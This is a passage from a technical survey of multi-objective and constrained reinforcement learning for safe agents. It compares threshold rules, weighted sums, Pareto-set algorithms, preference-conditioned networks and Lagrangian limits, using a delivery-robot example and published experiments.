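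After training, the threshold rule had the best score or came within 0.1 of it everywhere. SFELLA matched it except in Sokoban, where its average of 4.36 is what 19 careful runs and 81 careless ones would produce. When Smith and colleagues multiplied the impact reward by ten, SFELLA's Sokoban score rose to 40. The threshold rule was also sensitive to scaling. When they divided the impact reward by ten in Doors, its score fell from 43 to 25, while SFELLA's stayed at 43. They had expected SFELLA's smooth curve to handle rescaling better in general, but the results were mixed.

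SFELLA's clearest advantage was faster learning with breakable bottles. A threshold agent ignores its task until the impact forecast is good enough. Early in training, random exploration can lead it to a state where every action that would finish the task looks too risky, so it stops doing anything useful. In some runs, its progress stalled around episode 2,000 and recovered only around episode 4,000. SFELLA always gives the task some weight, so it keeps learning.

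The 2021 experiments also showed that small forecast errors can cause serious mistakes under a threshold rule. With a weighted sum, an error that makes the agent prefer the wrong action is usually harmless, because the two actions must have had similar scores. If one incident counts as much as two deliveries, misjudging a policy by 0.15 incidents shifts its score by only 0.3. Under a limit of 2.7 incidents, the same error could make E appear to cause 2.75, and the robot would switch to C and lose two deliveries per shift. An error in the other direction can admit a policy that breaks the limit.

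### When a good local choice is a bad overall choice

Q-learning builds a policy by making the best choice in each state, assuming that better choices later make the whole policy better. Even with better forecasts, that assumption can fail when outcomes are random and the rule for choosing between value vectors has a threshold.

*A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley, 2020) shows this with a small problem called Space Traders. A ship must deliver a shipment from planet A to planet B and return with the payment. On each leg it can take a slow, safe indirect route, a direct route where pirates may stop it, or a teleporter that is instant but fails more often. A failure on either leg ends the mission.

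| Route | A to B: chance of success | A to B: average time | B to A: chance of success | B to A: average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect | 1 | 12 | 1 | 10 |
| Direct | 0.9 | 5.5 | 0.9 | 7.9 |
| Teleport | 0.85 | 0 | 0.85 | 0 |

The owner wants the fastest policy with at least an 88% chance of completing the round trip. Three of the nine policies meet this threshold. Going indirectly both ways always succeeds and takes 22 units of time. Going out indirectly and returning directly succeeds 90% of the time and takes 12 + 7.9 = 19.9. The best policy is going out directly and returning indirectly, which also succeeds 90% of the time but takes only 5.5 + 0.9 × 10 = 14.5, because one ship in ten never makes the return trip.

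Q-learning works backwards from the end. At planet B, the teleporter's 85% chance is below the threshold, while the other two routes pass. The agent chooses the direct route because it is the faster of the two. At planet A, the agent therefore assumes it will return directly. Leaving by the direct route gives 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and teleporting gives 0.85 × 0.9 = 0.765, both below the threshold. The agent has to leave by the indirect route, and the resulting policy takes 19.9 units, which is 5.4 units slower than the best policy and no safer.

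The mistake is in the choice at B. There, the direct return looks better because its 0.9 chance of success and the indirect return's chance of 1 both pass the threshold. But a mission that goes out directly has a 10% risk of never reaching B, so the chances measured from the start are only 0.81 and 0.9. Only the indirect return now passes, so adding the same risk to both options has reversed their order.

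A weighted sum f can't produce such a reversal, because it distributes over averages:

f(0.9**x** + 0.1**y**) = 0.9f(**x**) + 0.1f(**y**)

With a weighted sum, if option **x** scores higher than another option at B, it still scores higher after the agent allows for the missions that end in **y**. Threshold rules and SFELLA don't guarantee this. A strict priority order does, although it isn't a weighted sum, because an option that is safer at B is still safer after both options lose the same share of missions. This is why Skalse and colleagues could prove that their action filter converges. In Space Traders, however, a strict order that puts safety first would choose the slow route both ways, since only that policy never fails.

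An example that Vamplew and colleagues take from planning research shows that an agent may need to consider situations it isn't in. A first step, which costs 1, leads to branch 1 with probability 0.2 and to branch 2 with probability 0.8. On branch 1, the agent can choose certain success at a cost of 50 or a 50% chance of success at a cost of 10. On branch 2, it can choose a 75% chance of success at a cost of 30 or certain failure at no cost. The overall chance of success must be at least 60%. An agent that applies this limit to each branch separately chooses certain success on branch 1, and its average cost is 35. Choosing the 50% chance on branch 1 instead lowers the average cost to 27 and still gives an overall chance of success of 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.7. That choice is acceptable only because the agent would have taken the 75% chance on branch 2.

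### The average outcome and the average score

Whether any of this matters depends on what the limit applies to. Suppose policy E causes one incident on three shifts out of five and five incidents on the other two. The average is 2.6, which meets a limit of 2.7 on the average, yet 40% of the shifts exceed 2.7. If **R** is the total reward vector of one run, the two ways of judging a policy are:

score of the average outcome = f(E[**R**])

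average of the scores = E[f(**R**)]

Scoring the average outcome and averaging the scores of individual outcomes give the same result for a weighted sum, but can give very different results for other rules. An insurer that pays for a year's incidents cares about the average outcome, but a patient who receives a treatment once cares about its result, so a hospital should score each patient's outcome and average the scores. If the Space Traders threshold applied to each mission separately, every mission would have to succeed, which only the slow route both ways achieves. Vamplew and colleagues therefore consider a per-mission threshold the wrong criterion for the ship's owner.

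When each run is scored separately, the agent can choose correctly if its running totals are added to the state, as described earlier. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences* (Peng, Tian and Fain, 2025) gives an example in which the score is the product of two totals. One option would add (1, 1) and another (10, 0). Considered alone, the first is better, with a product of 1 against 0. But an agent that has already collected (0, 10) would end with (1, 11) or (10, 10), so the second option is better, with a product of 100 against 11.

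Besides these totals, written here as the vector **R**, Peng and colleagues include the number of remaining steps k in the state. Without discounting, the value of the best policy then satisfies

V(s, **R**, k) = the highest value over actions a of E[V(s′, **R** + **r**(s, a), k − 1)]

When no steps remain, V is the score of **R**. Working backwards is valid again because the non-linear rule now applies only at the end, and everything before that is an ordinary average.

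Tracking the totals makes the set of states much larger, because the agent has to store a decision for every combination of them. Peng and colleagues therefore round each total down to a multiple of some step size α. A task with T steps, d objectives and at most one point per objective at each step then has roughly (T/α)ᵈ combinations. With 100 steps and α = 1, that is about 10,000 for two objectives and ten billion for five. Their guarantee that the result is close to optimal also requires a smooth scoring rule, which excludes hard thresholds because one more incident can change the score completely.

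They tested the method in grid worlds without randomness. In one, an agent gathered resources among enemies, and its score was the number of resources minus the cube of any damage beyond 2. The method averaged 3.40, compared with 1.44 for the best of four alternatives and 1.20 for a weighted sum. With only two objectives, as for the delivery robot, the extra states are probably manageable. Sometimes the agent doesn't need them. In the low-impact experiments, the impact so far depends only on how the surroundings differ from their original condition, which the agent can already see. Smith and colleagues found that tracking past rewards didn't improve results there.

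### Attempts to repair the threshold rule

Tracking the reward so far doesn't solve Space Traders when the limit applies to the average outcome, because every ship that reaches planet B has earned nothing yet for completing the mission, whichever route it took. The agent needs information about how many other ships failed on the way.

In *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments*, Ding, Vamplew and colleagues (2024) measured how often Q-learning finds the best policy and tested several fixes. They trained each version 20 times, for 20,000 missions each time. The standard method, which tracked the expected reward so far, found the best policy in only one run. It chose the indirect route out and the direct route back in 13 runs, and the slow route both ways in four. In the other two, it chose a policy that breaks the limit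 because it succeeds only 85% of the time.

Ding and colleagues then reduced the learning rate gradually to zero so that the forecasts stopped fluctuating. All 20 runs ended with the same wrong policy, going out indirectly and returning directly. Noise had caused the differences between the earlier runs, including the violations of the limit, but the main error came from choosing state by state.

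Ding and colleagues first tried to fix this by changing the reward for a failed mission from 0 to −1 and adjusting the threshold to match. A ship that took the direct route then arrived at B with an expected reward of −0.1, so the agent had information about the risk it had already run. The agent found the best policy in ten of 20 runs, and in all 20 when the learning rate shrank to zero. But this fix depended on the layout of the problem. When they added one more state between leaving A and the possible failure, the penalty came too late to be reflected in the expected reward on arrival at B, and the agent didn't find the best policy in any of the 20 runs.

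Another repair gave the agent statistics about all its missions. For each state, it estimated the probability p of getting there and the average outcome of missions that didn't. It then judged an action by

p × (reward so far + forecast for the action) + (1 − p) × (average outcome of the other missions)

This estimates the whole policy's average outcome, which the limit applies to. With a constant learning rate, the method found the best policy in 15 of 20 runs. In the other five, it chose policies with an 85% chance of success, below the limit. For a safety rule, that is worse than the standard method's usual mistake, which wasted time but met the limit.

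The threshold works for comparing complete policies. Applying it to the average outcomes of all nine identifies the right one. Vamplew and colleagues therefore point to two kinds of methods. Some adjust a whole policy according to its average results, like the second algorithm of Skalse and colleagues. Others keep several value vectors for each state and apply the threshold only at the start. With the second kind, the agent still has to work out which action in each later state belongs to the value vector it chose at the start, and existing methods didn't always provide a way to do this when outcomes were random.

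## Computing a set of policies that covers the possible trade-offs

The delivery robot example supplied six policies, but a real designer has to find the policies and can't try every possible one. Even a robot with 20 states and three actions has 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, ways to assign an action to each state. Four families of algorithm search for the few policies that some user might want. The first applies the learning update to whole sets of value vectors, and the second solves the task for one set of weights after another. The third trains a single network for all weights, and the fourth replaces the weighted sum with a rule that can also find policies on the rest of the Pareto front.

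### Passing back whole sets of value vectors

Q-learning passes one forecast back from each state to the state before it, so it needs weights to decide which forecast to pass. Barrett and Narayanan (2008), in *Learning All Optimal Policies with Multiple Criteria*, pass back every forecast that is best for some weights. Their algorithm, convex hull value iteration, starts from a model of the environment, meaning its rewards and the probabilities of moving between states. It repeats one update until the sets stop changing:

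Set(s, a) ← E[**r** + γ hull(Set(s′, a′) for all actions a′)]

The hull operation pools the vectors of all actions in the next state and deletes those that are not best under any weights. For example, if the robot hands over a parcel, it earns (1, 0) and arrives at the busy junction, where the forecasts were (6, −3) for driving fast, (5, −1) for driving slowly and (3, −0.5) for waiting. The algorithm keeps all three, because driving fast is best when avoiding an incident is worth less than 0.5 deliveries, waiting is best when it is worth more than 4, and driving slowly is best in between. With γ = 0.9, the set for handing over the parcel becomes (6.4, −2.7), (5.5, −0.9) and (3.7, −0.45).

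Random outcomes make the sets larger. Suppose an action takes the robot to the junction half the time and otherwise to a lift with two useful options. The robot can then combine any of the three plans for the junction with either plan for the lift. The algorithm averages the values of the two plans in each of the six combinations, then again deletes the combinations that are not best for any weights.

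For any fixed weights, taking the best vector on each side of the update produces the ordinary single-reward update. Barrett and Narayanan use this to prove that the final sets contain a best policy for every weighting. A version that learns from experience needs an off-policy method, which can learn about policies other than the one the robot is following.

The algorithm was tested on a small grid where an agent fetches two resources past two enemy squares. Each step onto an enemy square carries a 10% risk of an attack, which brings a one-point penalty, destroys the agent's load and sends it home. Six policies were each best for some weighting of the objectives. They ranged from fetching one resource and avoiding both enemies to fetching both resources and walking through both enemy squares.

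The main obstacle is the size of the sets. In the worst case, every policy is best for some weights. With n vectors per set and d objectives, a simple implementation can multiply the computation for each update by n to the power 2⌊d/2⌋, where ⌊d/2⌋ is d/2 rounded down. For 100 vectors and four objectives, that is a factor of 100 million. Barrett and Narayanan expect up to five objectives to be manageable, which seems plausible only if the sets stay small. Ruling out some weights can keep them smaller. For example, a warehouse that would never value an avoided incident at less than one delivery doesn't need policy A.

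Convex hull value iteration also deletes policy E. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning using Sets of Pareto Dominating Policies* (Van Moffaert and Nowé, 2014) introduces Pareto Q-learning, which works without a model and keeps E because it deletes only dominated vectors. Ordinary Q-learning moves an old forecast towards a new target, but when both are sets of vectors, it is unclear which old vector belongs to which new one. Pareto Q-learning therefore stores the average immediate reward separately from the set of future vectors and adds the two to make a forecast.

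Once a manager has chosen a vector from the set, the robot needs a way to achieve it. d'Almeida and Mossé (2026), in *Design Principles for Tabular Multi-Policy MORL in Infinite Horizons*, explain how Pareto Q-learning does this. The robot subtracts each reward from its target, divides the remainder by the discount factor, and looks for the action that matches the result. If the manager chose (6.4, −2.7) and the robot has just earned (1, 0), the remainder is (5.4, −2.7). Dividing by 0.9 gives (6, −3), so the robot should drive fast. If the robot instead picked any undominated action at the junction, it might combine the start of one policy with the end of another. When d'Almeida and Mossé tried this, many of the outcomes were dominated.

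Pareto sets can also grow much faster than convex coverage sets. Policies that act differently on a second visit to a state can dominate policies that always act the same way there, so the number of policies worth keeping can grow exponentially with the length of the task.

### Tasks without an end

Discounting keeps the totals finite when a robot works indefinitely, but it also counts later incidents less and can change which trade-offs appear on the front. d'Almeida and Mossé therefore use undiscounted totals, but these ignore how long a route takes. If two routes have the same number of incidents, one with ten deliveries after 100 steps seems to dominate one with three deliveries after ten steps, although the second delivers three times as fast.

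Their method stores each route's length with its total reward and treats length as an extra objective, so the shorter route isn't discarded when routes are compared. It then shows the user the rewards per step. For owners who want the robot to act the same way whenever it returns to a state, the method also detects when a route forms a loop, since the robot can repeat the loop and collect its rewards forever.

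The test used a version of the submarine treasure game in which the submarine returns to its starting point after each treasure. Over 20 runs of 10,000 steps, policies that could vary their behaviour on repeat visits covered the whole Pareto front. Policies that always acted the same way in a given state covered only the part that weighted sums can select, and without loop detection they covered almost nothing. Removing the length objective made no difference, but the game already penalises time, so this test couldn't show whether other tasks need that objective.

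### Solving for one set of weights at a time

A designer with a good single-objective learner can call it repeatedly with different weights. Trying weights on an evenly spaced grid wastes effort where one policy stays best over a wide range, and can miss a policy that is best only in a narrow one. Optimistic linear support uses the value vectors it has already found to choose the next weights. It needs a learner that returns value vectors and a threshold for the smallest gain worth pursuing, and it works as follows:

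1. Find the best policy for each objective alone.
2. Find the corner weights, where two stored policies tie for best.
3. Estimate the most that any new policy could gain at each corner, and run the learner at the corner with the largest possible gain.
4. If the new policy beats the stored ones, add it to the set and recompute the corners.
5. Stop when no unsolved corner could gain more than the threshold.

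The algorithm only has to check the weights at the corners. Between two neighbouring corners, one stored policy is best and its score changes along a straight line. The best achievable score is the highest of many such lines, so its graph can only bend upwards. The gap between the best achievable score and the stored policy's score is therefore largest at one of the corners.

The table shows a run on the robot's six policies. The weight is the number of deliveries that one avoided incident is worth, and all scores are in deliveries.

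| Solve | Price | Policy found | Its score | Best stored score | New ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | A | 10 | none | none |
| 2 | safety only | D | no incidents | none | 1.25 |
| 3 | 1.25 | B | 4.25 | 0 | 0.4 and 2.67 |
| 4 | 2.67 | C | 2.33 | 0 | 1.5 and 5 |
| 5 | 5 | C or D | 0 | 0 | none |
| 6 | 0.4 | A or B | 6.8 | 6.8 | none |
| 7 | 1.5 | B or C | 3.5 | 3.5 | none |

After the third solve, the algorithm has two penalties per incident left to try, 0.4 and 2.67. The solves so far show that no policy makes more than ten deliveries, causes fewer than zero incidents or scores above 4.25 at a penalty of 1.25. Within those limits, a new policy could raise the best score by at most 1.36 deliveries at 0.4 and 4.25 at 2.67, so the algorithm tries 2.67 first and finds C.

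The algorithm finds A, B, C and D, the full convex coverage set, in seven solves. The last three add no policies, which proves that the set is complete. With a threshold of 2.5 deliveries, the run would have stopped after the fourth solve with the same four policies, because the largest possible gain was then 2.33. The algorithm never finds E, because no weights make it the best policy.

The proof assumes that the learner finds the best policy each time. If the learner got stuck on A at a price of 1.25, the algorithm would find no improvement and stop with A and D. The manager could then choose only between eight incidents per shift and a parked robot. Mossalam and colleagues acknowledge that deep Q-learning gives no bound on such errors. Their version estimates possible gains by assuming that every earlier run found the best policy, so its stopping rule doesn't guarantee a complete set.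 Later versions also use stored policies to estimate what a new one could gain.

Training a new network from scratch for every set of weights is slow. Nearby weights usually have similar best policies, so Mossalam and colleagues also tried copying the network trained for the nearest weights. In the treasure game, with the submarine's coordinates as input, training from scratch gave the largest errors. But copying the whole network increased the error considerably if that network already had the best policy for the new weights. Resetting the copied network's last layer to random values reduced this problem.

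### Measuring a set of policies

For larger tasks, designers can only approximate the coverage set and need a way to compare approximations. Felten, Talbi and Danoy (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition*, say a good approximation should be close to the best achievable outcomes and offer a wide range of compromises. Researchers often combine these two qualities in a single number, which can hide differences in safety.

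**Hypervolume** is the area (or volume, with more than two objectives) of the outcomes that the set matches or beats, measured from a reference point. With a reference point of no deliveries and ten incidents, the robot's convex coverage set has a hypervolume of 70. Removing A lowers it by 4, and removing C lowers it by 10. Removing D, the only incident-free policy, doesn't change it, because a parked robot makes no more deliveries than the reference point. A more lenient reference point makes A, the most dangerous policy, look more valuable than C, a careful one. With a reference point of no deliveries and 20 incidents, removing A lowers the hypervolume by 24, while removing C still lowers it by 10.

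**Expected utility** is the average score users would get if each received the best policy in the set for their weights:

expected utility = E[highest **w** · **V** in the set], averaged over users' weights **w**

Suppose nine in ten owners value avoiding an incident as much as one delivery, and the tenth values it as much as four. The full set has an expected utility of 4.6, and a set containing only B has 4.1. The 0.5 difference comes entirely from the cautious owner, whose score drops from 1 to −4. A related measure scores the policy that a network produces for each user's weights. The two measures can differ greatly, because expected utility ignores a dangerous policy whenever another in the set scores higher.

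**Worst-case utility loss** is the largest gap, over all weights, between the best achievable score and the best score in the set. If the robot had only A, B and D, the loss would be 2.33 deliveries, which occurs when one incident counts as much as 2.67 deliveries. A low worst-case loss means that even the cautious owner loses little, but calculating it requires the true best score for every weighting, which researchers usually know only for small problems. The measure also doesn't cover users who choose without weights. For example, the set A, B, C and D has no loss, but it lacks policy E, which the manager with the limit of 2.7 incidents would choose.

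### One network for every set of weights

Storing a separate network for each policy takes a lot of memory when there are many useful trade-offs. A preference-conditioned network takes the weights on the objectives as an input along with the state, so a user can request another trade-off by changing those weights. The designer supplies the vector rewards and a range of possible weights, and training produces one network that replaces the separate networks.

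The networks of Abels and colleagues, described earlier, chose the next action using only the forecasts for the current weights. Yang, Sun and Narasimhan (2019), in *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation*, also search the forecasts that the network makes for other weights. Their envelope update has two steps:

(a′, **w**′) = the action and weights with the highest **w** · **Q**(s′, a′, **w**′)

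target for **Q**(s, a, **w**) = **r** + γ**Q**(s′, a′, **w**′)

The current weights **w** still do the scoring. The other weights **w**′ only tell the network which policy's forecast to look up.

Suppose that at the junction the network has learned the correct forecast for driving slowly, (5, −1), when its input price is 1, but still forecasts (4, −2) when the input price is 2. An update using only the forecasts for price 2 would choose waiting, which scores 2, and produce a target of (3.7, −0.45) for handing over the parcel. The envelope update instead uses (5, −1), which scores 3 at price 2, and produces a target of (5.5, −0.9). This is valid because a robot with a price of 2 can follow the policy learned for a price of 1, and that policy's deliveries and incidents don't depend on the price used to score them.

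The algorithm can also reuse each stored step by replaying it with many randomly chosen weights, because the recorded state, action, rewards and next state are valid for any weights.

Yang and colleagues prove that each exact update reduces the largest error in the weighted scores to at most γ times its previous size, so repeated updates converge to the best score for every weighting. But the proof assumes that each update finds the highest value over all possible weights, and a practical algorithm can only search a sample of them.

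The network also has to represent sudden jumps from one policy to another, which makes training unstable. Yang and colleagues therefore begin by minimising the squared error in the whole vector and gradually switch to minimising the error in its weighted total. In Super Mario Bros., their agent achieved about twice the average utility of a conditioned network without the envelope update.

Choosing from more value estimates also adds to Q-learning's usual overestimation. With three actions and ten sampled weights, the update takes the highest of 30 estimates instead of three. If one of them doesn't account for a danger, the error can spread to policies for other weights, including those of cautious users.

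A single network may also struggle when different weights require very different behaviour. In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Using Routed Ensembles and Trajectory Attribution*, Zhang, Xiong and Zhang (2026) train a small group of policies instead. Their algorithm assigns each recorded run to the policy with the highest estimated return for that run's weights, then trains each policy only on its own runs. It scored 4.3% higher than the strongest alternative on a set of robot-arm tasks and improved hypervolume by an average of 8% on a standard set of multi-objective tasks.

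They also derive a measure of conflict, Γ, from how much the policies differ in the states they visit and the actions they take there. Γ is 0 if these are the same for all the policies, and at most K − 1 for K policies. The bound on the total score lost during learning grows with √(1 + Γ), so four policies with nothing in common can double it. The theory assumes that mixtures of a few basic policies can reproduce the best behaviour for any weights. This holds only roughly for a simulated hopping robot, where increasing the number of basic policies from 3 to 15 reduced the average mismatch only from 0.443 to 0.231.

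### When training data narrows the choice

Some methods try to learn more from each run through hindsight relabelling, a technique for robots that learn to reach goals. A robot that was sent to a shelf but ended up at a door can use the run as an example of how to reach the door. For a preference-conditioned network, these methods replace the requested weights with the trade-off the agent achieved.

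In *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Bonin, Strickland and Durand (2026) found that hindsight relabelling often does serious harm. They tested four algorithms on nine simulated control tasks, training each for 150,000 steps and usually repeating each experiment 16 times. Relabelling reduced expected utility in 19 of the 36 algorithm-task combinations, by up to four standard deviations. It helped in one and made no clear difference in the other 16.

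The usual relabelling rule has a safety flaw because it replaces negative totals with zero before turning them into weights. Eight deliveries and three incidents, (8, −3), would become (8, 0) and then weights of (1, 0), so the network would learn that the user cared only about deliveries. Bonin and colleagues found this problem with penalties for energy use, where between 86% and 100% of the relabelled weights were uninformative. Correcting the rule removed the harm on one walking task. But all 19 harmful results come from the corrected rule, so the flaw explains only part of the harm.

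The larger cause is that relabelling reduces the variety of trade-offs the network trains on. If a hopping robot keeps falling after a short shuffle, relabelling treats the shuffle as what the user wanted, whatever weights the user gave. The network then trains repeatedly on a few trade-offs and rarely on the rest. In the 19 combinations that relabelling harmed, an average of 69% of possible weights gave less than 90% of the utility reached without it. Bonin and colleagues call this share abandoned preference mass.

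Checking the training error or the variety of the policies would not have revealed the problem. The networks' errors were smaller on relabelled data in 34 of the 36 combinations because the data had become narrower and easier to fit. In one hopping task, the policies remained varied but performed worse for every weighting. A designer therefore has to measure performance across the range of weights, including those of cautious users.

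Bonin and colleagues' simple remedy was to mix the weights, using 75% of the requested weights and 25% of the achieved ones. This restored performance in 16 of the 19 harmed combinations and reduced the abandoned share from 69% to 6%, but it made one previously unaffected combination worse. In a test on one hopping task, relabelling half the steps did no harm, but relabelling all of them cut performance by 3.5 standard deviations. Even a minority of the original requests kept the network's range broad. These experiments used only two or three objectives and didn't count accidents directly.

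### Reaching policies that no weights select

Pareto Q-learning can find policy E, but its sets become too large for complex tasks. Another approach is to change the scoring rule to the Chebyshev rule, which compares each policy with an ideal outcome, such as 10 deliveries and no incidents, and chooses the policy whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. B makes 2 fewer deliveries than this ideal and has 3 more incidents. The differences are 3 and 2.6 for E, and 5 and 1 for C. If each incident counts 1.1 times as much as a delivery, the largest shortfalls are 3.3 for B, 3 for E and 5 for C, so the rule selects E.

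Van Moffaert and Nowé warn that Q-learning isn't guaranteed to find the best policy under this rule because, as in Space Traders, the best choice in a later state can depend on what happens elsewhere. Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026), in *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, avoid this problem by scoring the average outcome of the whole policy.

They also let the policy choose actions at random. Like the earlier mixture of B and C, this fills in the concave parts of the Pareto front. But the policy that maximizes the weighted sum still switches from B to C at a weight of 1.5, where every mixture of the two ties, so a user who wants something in between can't reliably get it by adjusting the weight.

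Kubo and colleagues use a smooth version of the Chebyshev rule:

u(**V**) = −τ ln(Σ exp(wₖ(Iₖ − Vₖ)/τ))

Here I is the ideal outcome, the sum runs over the objectives k, and τ controls the smoothing. As τ approaches zero, u approaches minus the largest weighted shortfall. They prove that every set of positive weights selects exactly one outcome on the Pareto front and that every outcome on the front is best for some weights. Small changes in the weights cause only small changes in the outcome, provided no weight gets too close to zero.

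With equal weights and almost no smoothing, the rule gives the robot 7.4 deliveries and 2.6 incidents, the same as mixing B and C in a ratio of four to one. Counting incidents 10% more heavily changes this to 7.25 deliveries and 2.5 incidents.

The algorithm starts with any policy and calculates how much a small improvement in each objective would raise u. It uses these amounts as temporary weights, improves the policy under those weights and repeats. A penalty for moving too far from the previous policy keeps the policy from jumping back and forth. If the robot follows B and the weights are equal, its shortfall is larger for incidents than for deliveries, so the next round puts more weight on safety. After k rounds, the remaining error is at most proportional to 1/k.

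These guarantees apply to problems small enough to fit in a table. For larger ones, Kubo and colleagues trained a preference-conditioned network and compared it with five other methods on eight tasks, with two million steps and eight runs per task. Its average rank for hypervolume was 1.75, where 1 is best, while the weighted-sum method averaged 4.25. For expected utility, the ranks were 3.12 and 3.88, a difference within the margins of error. The network therefore covered more of the front but was not clearly better for users with weighted preferences. For continuous robot control, Kubo and colleagues tested only a simpler version because the full update was harder to keep stable.

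### A truck that trades safety, time and energy

Pathare, Laine and Chehreghani (2026), in *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles*, combined linear support with a preference-conditioned network. The network chose speeds, following distances and lane changes for a simulated 44-tonne truck on three kilometres of motorway. Its reward vector was in euros:

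- **Safety:** 4.41 for arriving, minus 1,000 for a collision.
- **Time:** minus the driver's wages, at 50 per hour.
- **Energy:** minus the cost of electricity, at 0.50 per kilowatt-hour.

A separate safety filter blocked lane changes when the gaps to other vehicles were too small. Linear support chose 100 sets of weights one at a time, and the network trained for 10,000 steps after each choice. About half the training used the newest weights and the rest used earlier ones, so that the network wouldn't forget other trade-offs.

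Pathare and colleagues then tested 500 sets of weights in each of three traffic densities, with five trips per set. They discarded every policy that had a collision and kept those that no other policy beat on both time and energy. In medium traffic, 22 policies remained, including these five:

| Completed trips | Average speed (m/s) | Energy cost (€) | Driver cost (€) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 1.4 | 0.12 | 2.78 |
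| 3 of 5 | 13.5 | 1.24 | 2.41 |
| 5 of 5 | 19.4 | 1.78 | 2.15 |
| 5 of 5 | 20.8 | 1.94 | 1.96 |
| 5 of 5 | 22.1 | 2.16 | 1.85 |

The policies that always arrived offered a sensible but narrow range of trade-offs. Driving at 22.1 instead of 19.4 metres per second saved €0.30 in wages but added €0.38 in energy costs. On an empty road, the cheapest successful policy cost €3.74 per trip, close to the €3.68 that Pathare and colleagues calculated for the best constant speed.

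Only 11 of the 22 policies completed all five trips. The slowest ran out of time but stayed on the front because it used so little energy, like the parked delivery robot. The reward design contributes to this because arriving and avoiding collisions belong to the same objective, so giving that objective less weight also reduces the truck's reward for arriving. The penalty for a collision is about 227 times the reward for arriving, and no choice of weights can change that ratio.

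The network did better than a version of linear support that used Q-learning. After 500,000 training steps in medium traffic, its expected utility was 0.34, compared with −0.16 for the Q-learning version. The policies produced for the requested weights had an average utility of −0.30 for the network and −22.7 for the Q-learning version. Most of the Q-learning version's failures did not show up in its expected utility, which counted only the best policy in the set for each weighting. Each collision carried a penalty of 1,000, so occasional crashes would explain such a low average.

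Five trips per policy are also too few to establish safety, since a policy that crashes on one trip in ten has a 59% chance of completing all five without a collision.

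## Safety as a hard limit that users can set

A user who gives safety a weight controls the number of incidents only indirectly, because the robot follows the policy with the best weighted total, however many incidents that policy causes. At a weight of 0.7 deliveries per incident, policy B is best and causes three incidents per shift. If a busy season doubled the incidents under every policy, B would still be best but would cause six. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts methods that add safety to the list of objectives with methods that put a limit on it. Under a limit, the owner fixes the expected number of incidents and the weight adjusts to meet it.

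### From a limit to a price

With a limit of d expected incidents per shift, the constrained problem is:

maximise E[deliveries] subject to E[incidents] ≤ d

To connect this with weights, we can charge the robot a price λ for every expected incident above the limit and credit it for every one below:

L = deliveries − λ(incidents − d)

For a fixed λ, the term λd is the same for every policy, so the policy with the highest L also scores best when each incident carries a penalty of λ. This penalty is called a Lagrange multiplier.

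A policy that meets the limit incurs no penalty, so its L is at least its number of deliveries. For any penalty rate, the highest L that any policy reaches is therefore a ceiling on how many deliveries a policy can make within the limit. The table shows these ceilings for a limit of 2.7 incidents.

| Price λ | Best policy | Its score | Ceiling on deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | A or B | 6.8 | 7.88 |
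| 1 | B | 5 | 7.7 |
| 1.5 | B or C | 3.5 | 7.55 |
| 2 | C | 3 | 8.4 |

The lowest upper bound on average deliveries is 7.55, at a penalty of 1.5 per incident. Neither B nor C reaches it alone, since B breaks the limit and C makes only five deliveries. If the robot runs B with probability 0.85 and C otherwise, it averages 0.85 × 8 + 0.15 × 5 = 7.55 deliveries and 0.85 × 3 + 0.15 × 1 = 2.7 incidents, which is exactly the limit. No policy can do better within the limit. B and C are used because they tie for the best score at this penalty, and their probabilities are chosen so that average incidents meet the limit. With a single limit, a mixture of two policies is always enough.

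The multiplier also measures how many more deliveries a looser limit would allow. Raising the limit from 2.7 to 2.8 incidents increases deliveries by 0.15, to 7.7, which is a rate of 1.5 deliveries per extra incident. A manager who thinks avoiding an incident is worth four deliveries has therefore set the limit too high.

A learning algorithm doesn't know the right penalty weight in advance, so a common solution, also used in LexiSafe, is to raise the weight while the policy exceeds the limit and lower it otherwise. In the example, the robot learns A or B whenever the weight is below 1.5. Both exceed the limit, so the weight rises. Above 1.5, the robot learns C or D, which don't exceed the limit, so the weight falls. The weight settles near 1.5, but the policy can keep switching, and a designer who stops training at the wrong moment gets B. Kim, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Conflict-Averse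 Gradient Aggregation for Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, add that changing the policy and the weight together can make training diverge, because an error in one disrupts the other.

With a model of the environment, a planner can avoid this search. Expected deliveries and incidents both depend linearly on how often the robot takes each action in each state, so the constrained problem is a linear program, which standard software can solve. *Multi-objective properties*, a page in the manual for PRISM, a program that analyses probabilistic models, gives the example of minimising expected power use while keeping the expected total for a queue below a bound. PRISM can solve such problems by linear programming or by solving a series of simpler problems.

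### What a limit on the average allows

The mixture of B and C makes 0.55 more deliveries than policy E and meets the limit exactly. But on 85% of shifts the robot follows a policy that averages three incidents per shift. If incidents happen independently and at a steady rate, about half of all shifts will have three or more. Policy E is only slightly better, at 48%, because its limit also applies to the average number of incidents.

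*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that its limit applies to the expected cost, not to the cost of every run. The paper also guarantees safety "with high probability". This is the probability, given the randomness in the learning process, that all the policies selected during training have an expected cost within the limit, so a 95% guarantee doesn't mean that 95% of shifts stay within it.

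Some methods aim for safety at every moment instead. *Safe Score Matching* (2026) trains a policy to meet a safety condition in every state. The policy ends with almost no safety cost, although the cost peaks during the first 100,000 training steps. Li and colleagues also allow limits on single time steps, but these limits apply to the average over runs, so a limit of 0.01 incidents at step 40 allows one run in a hundred to have an incident at that step.

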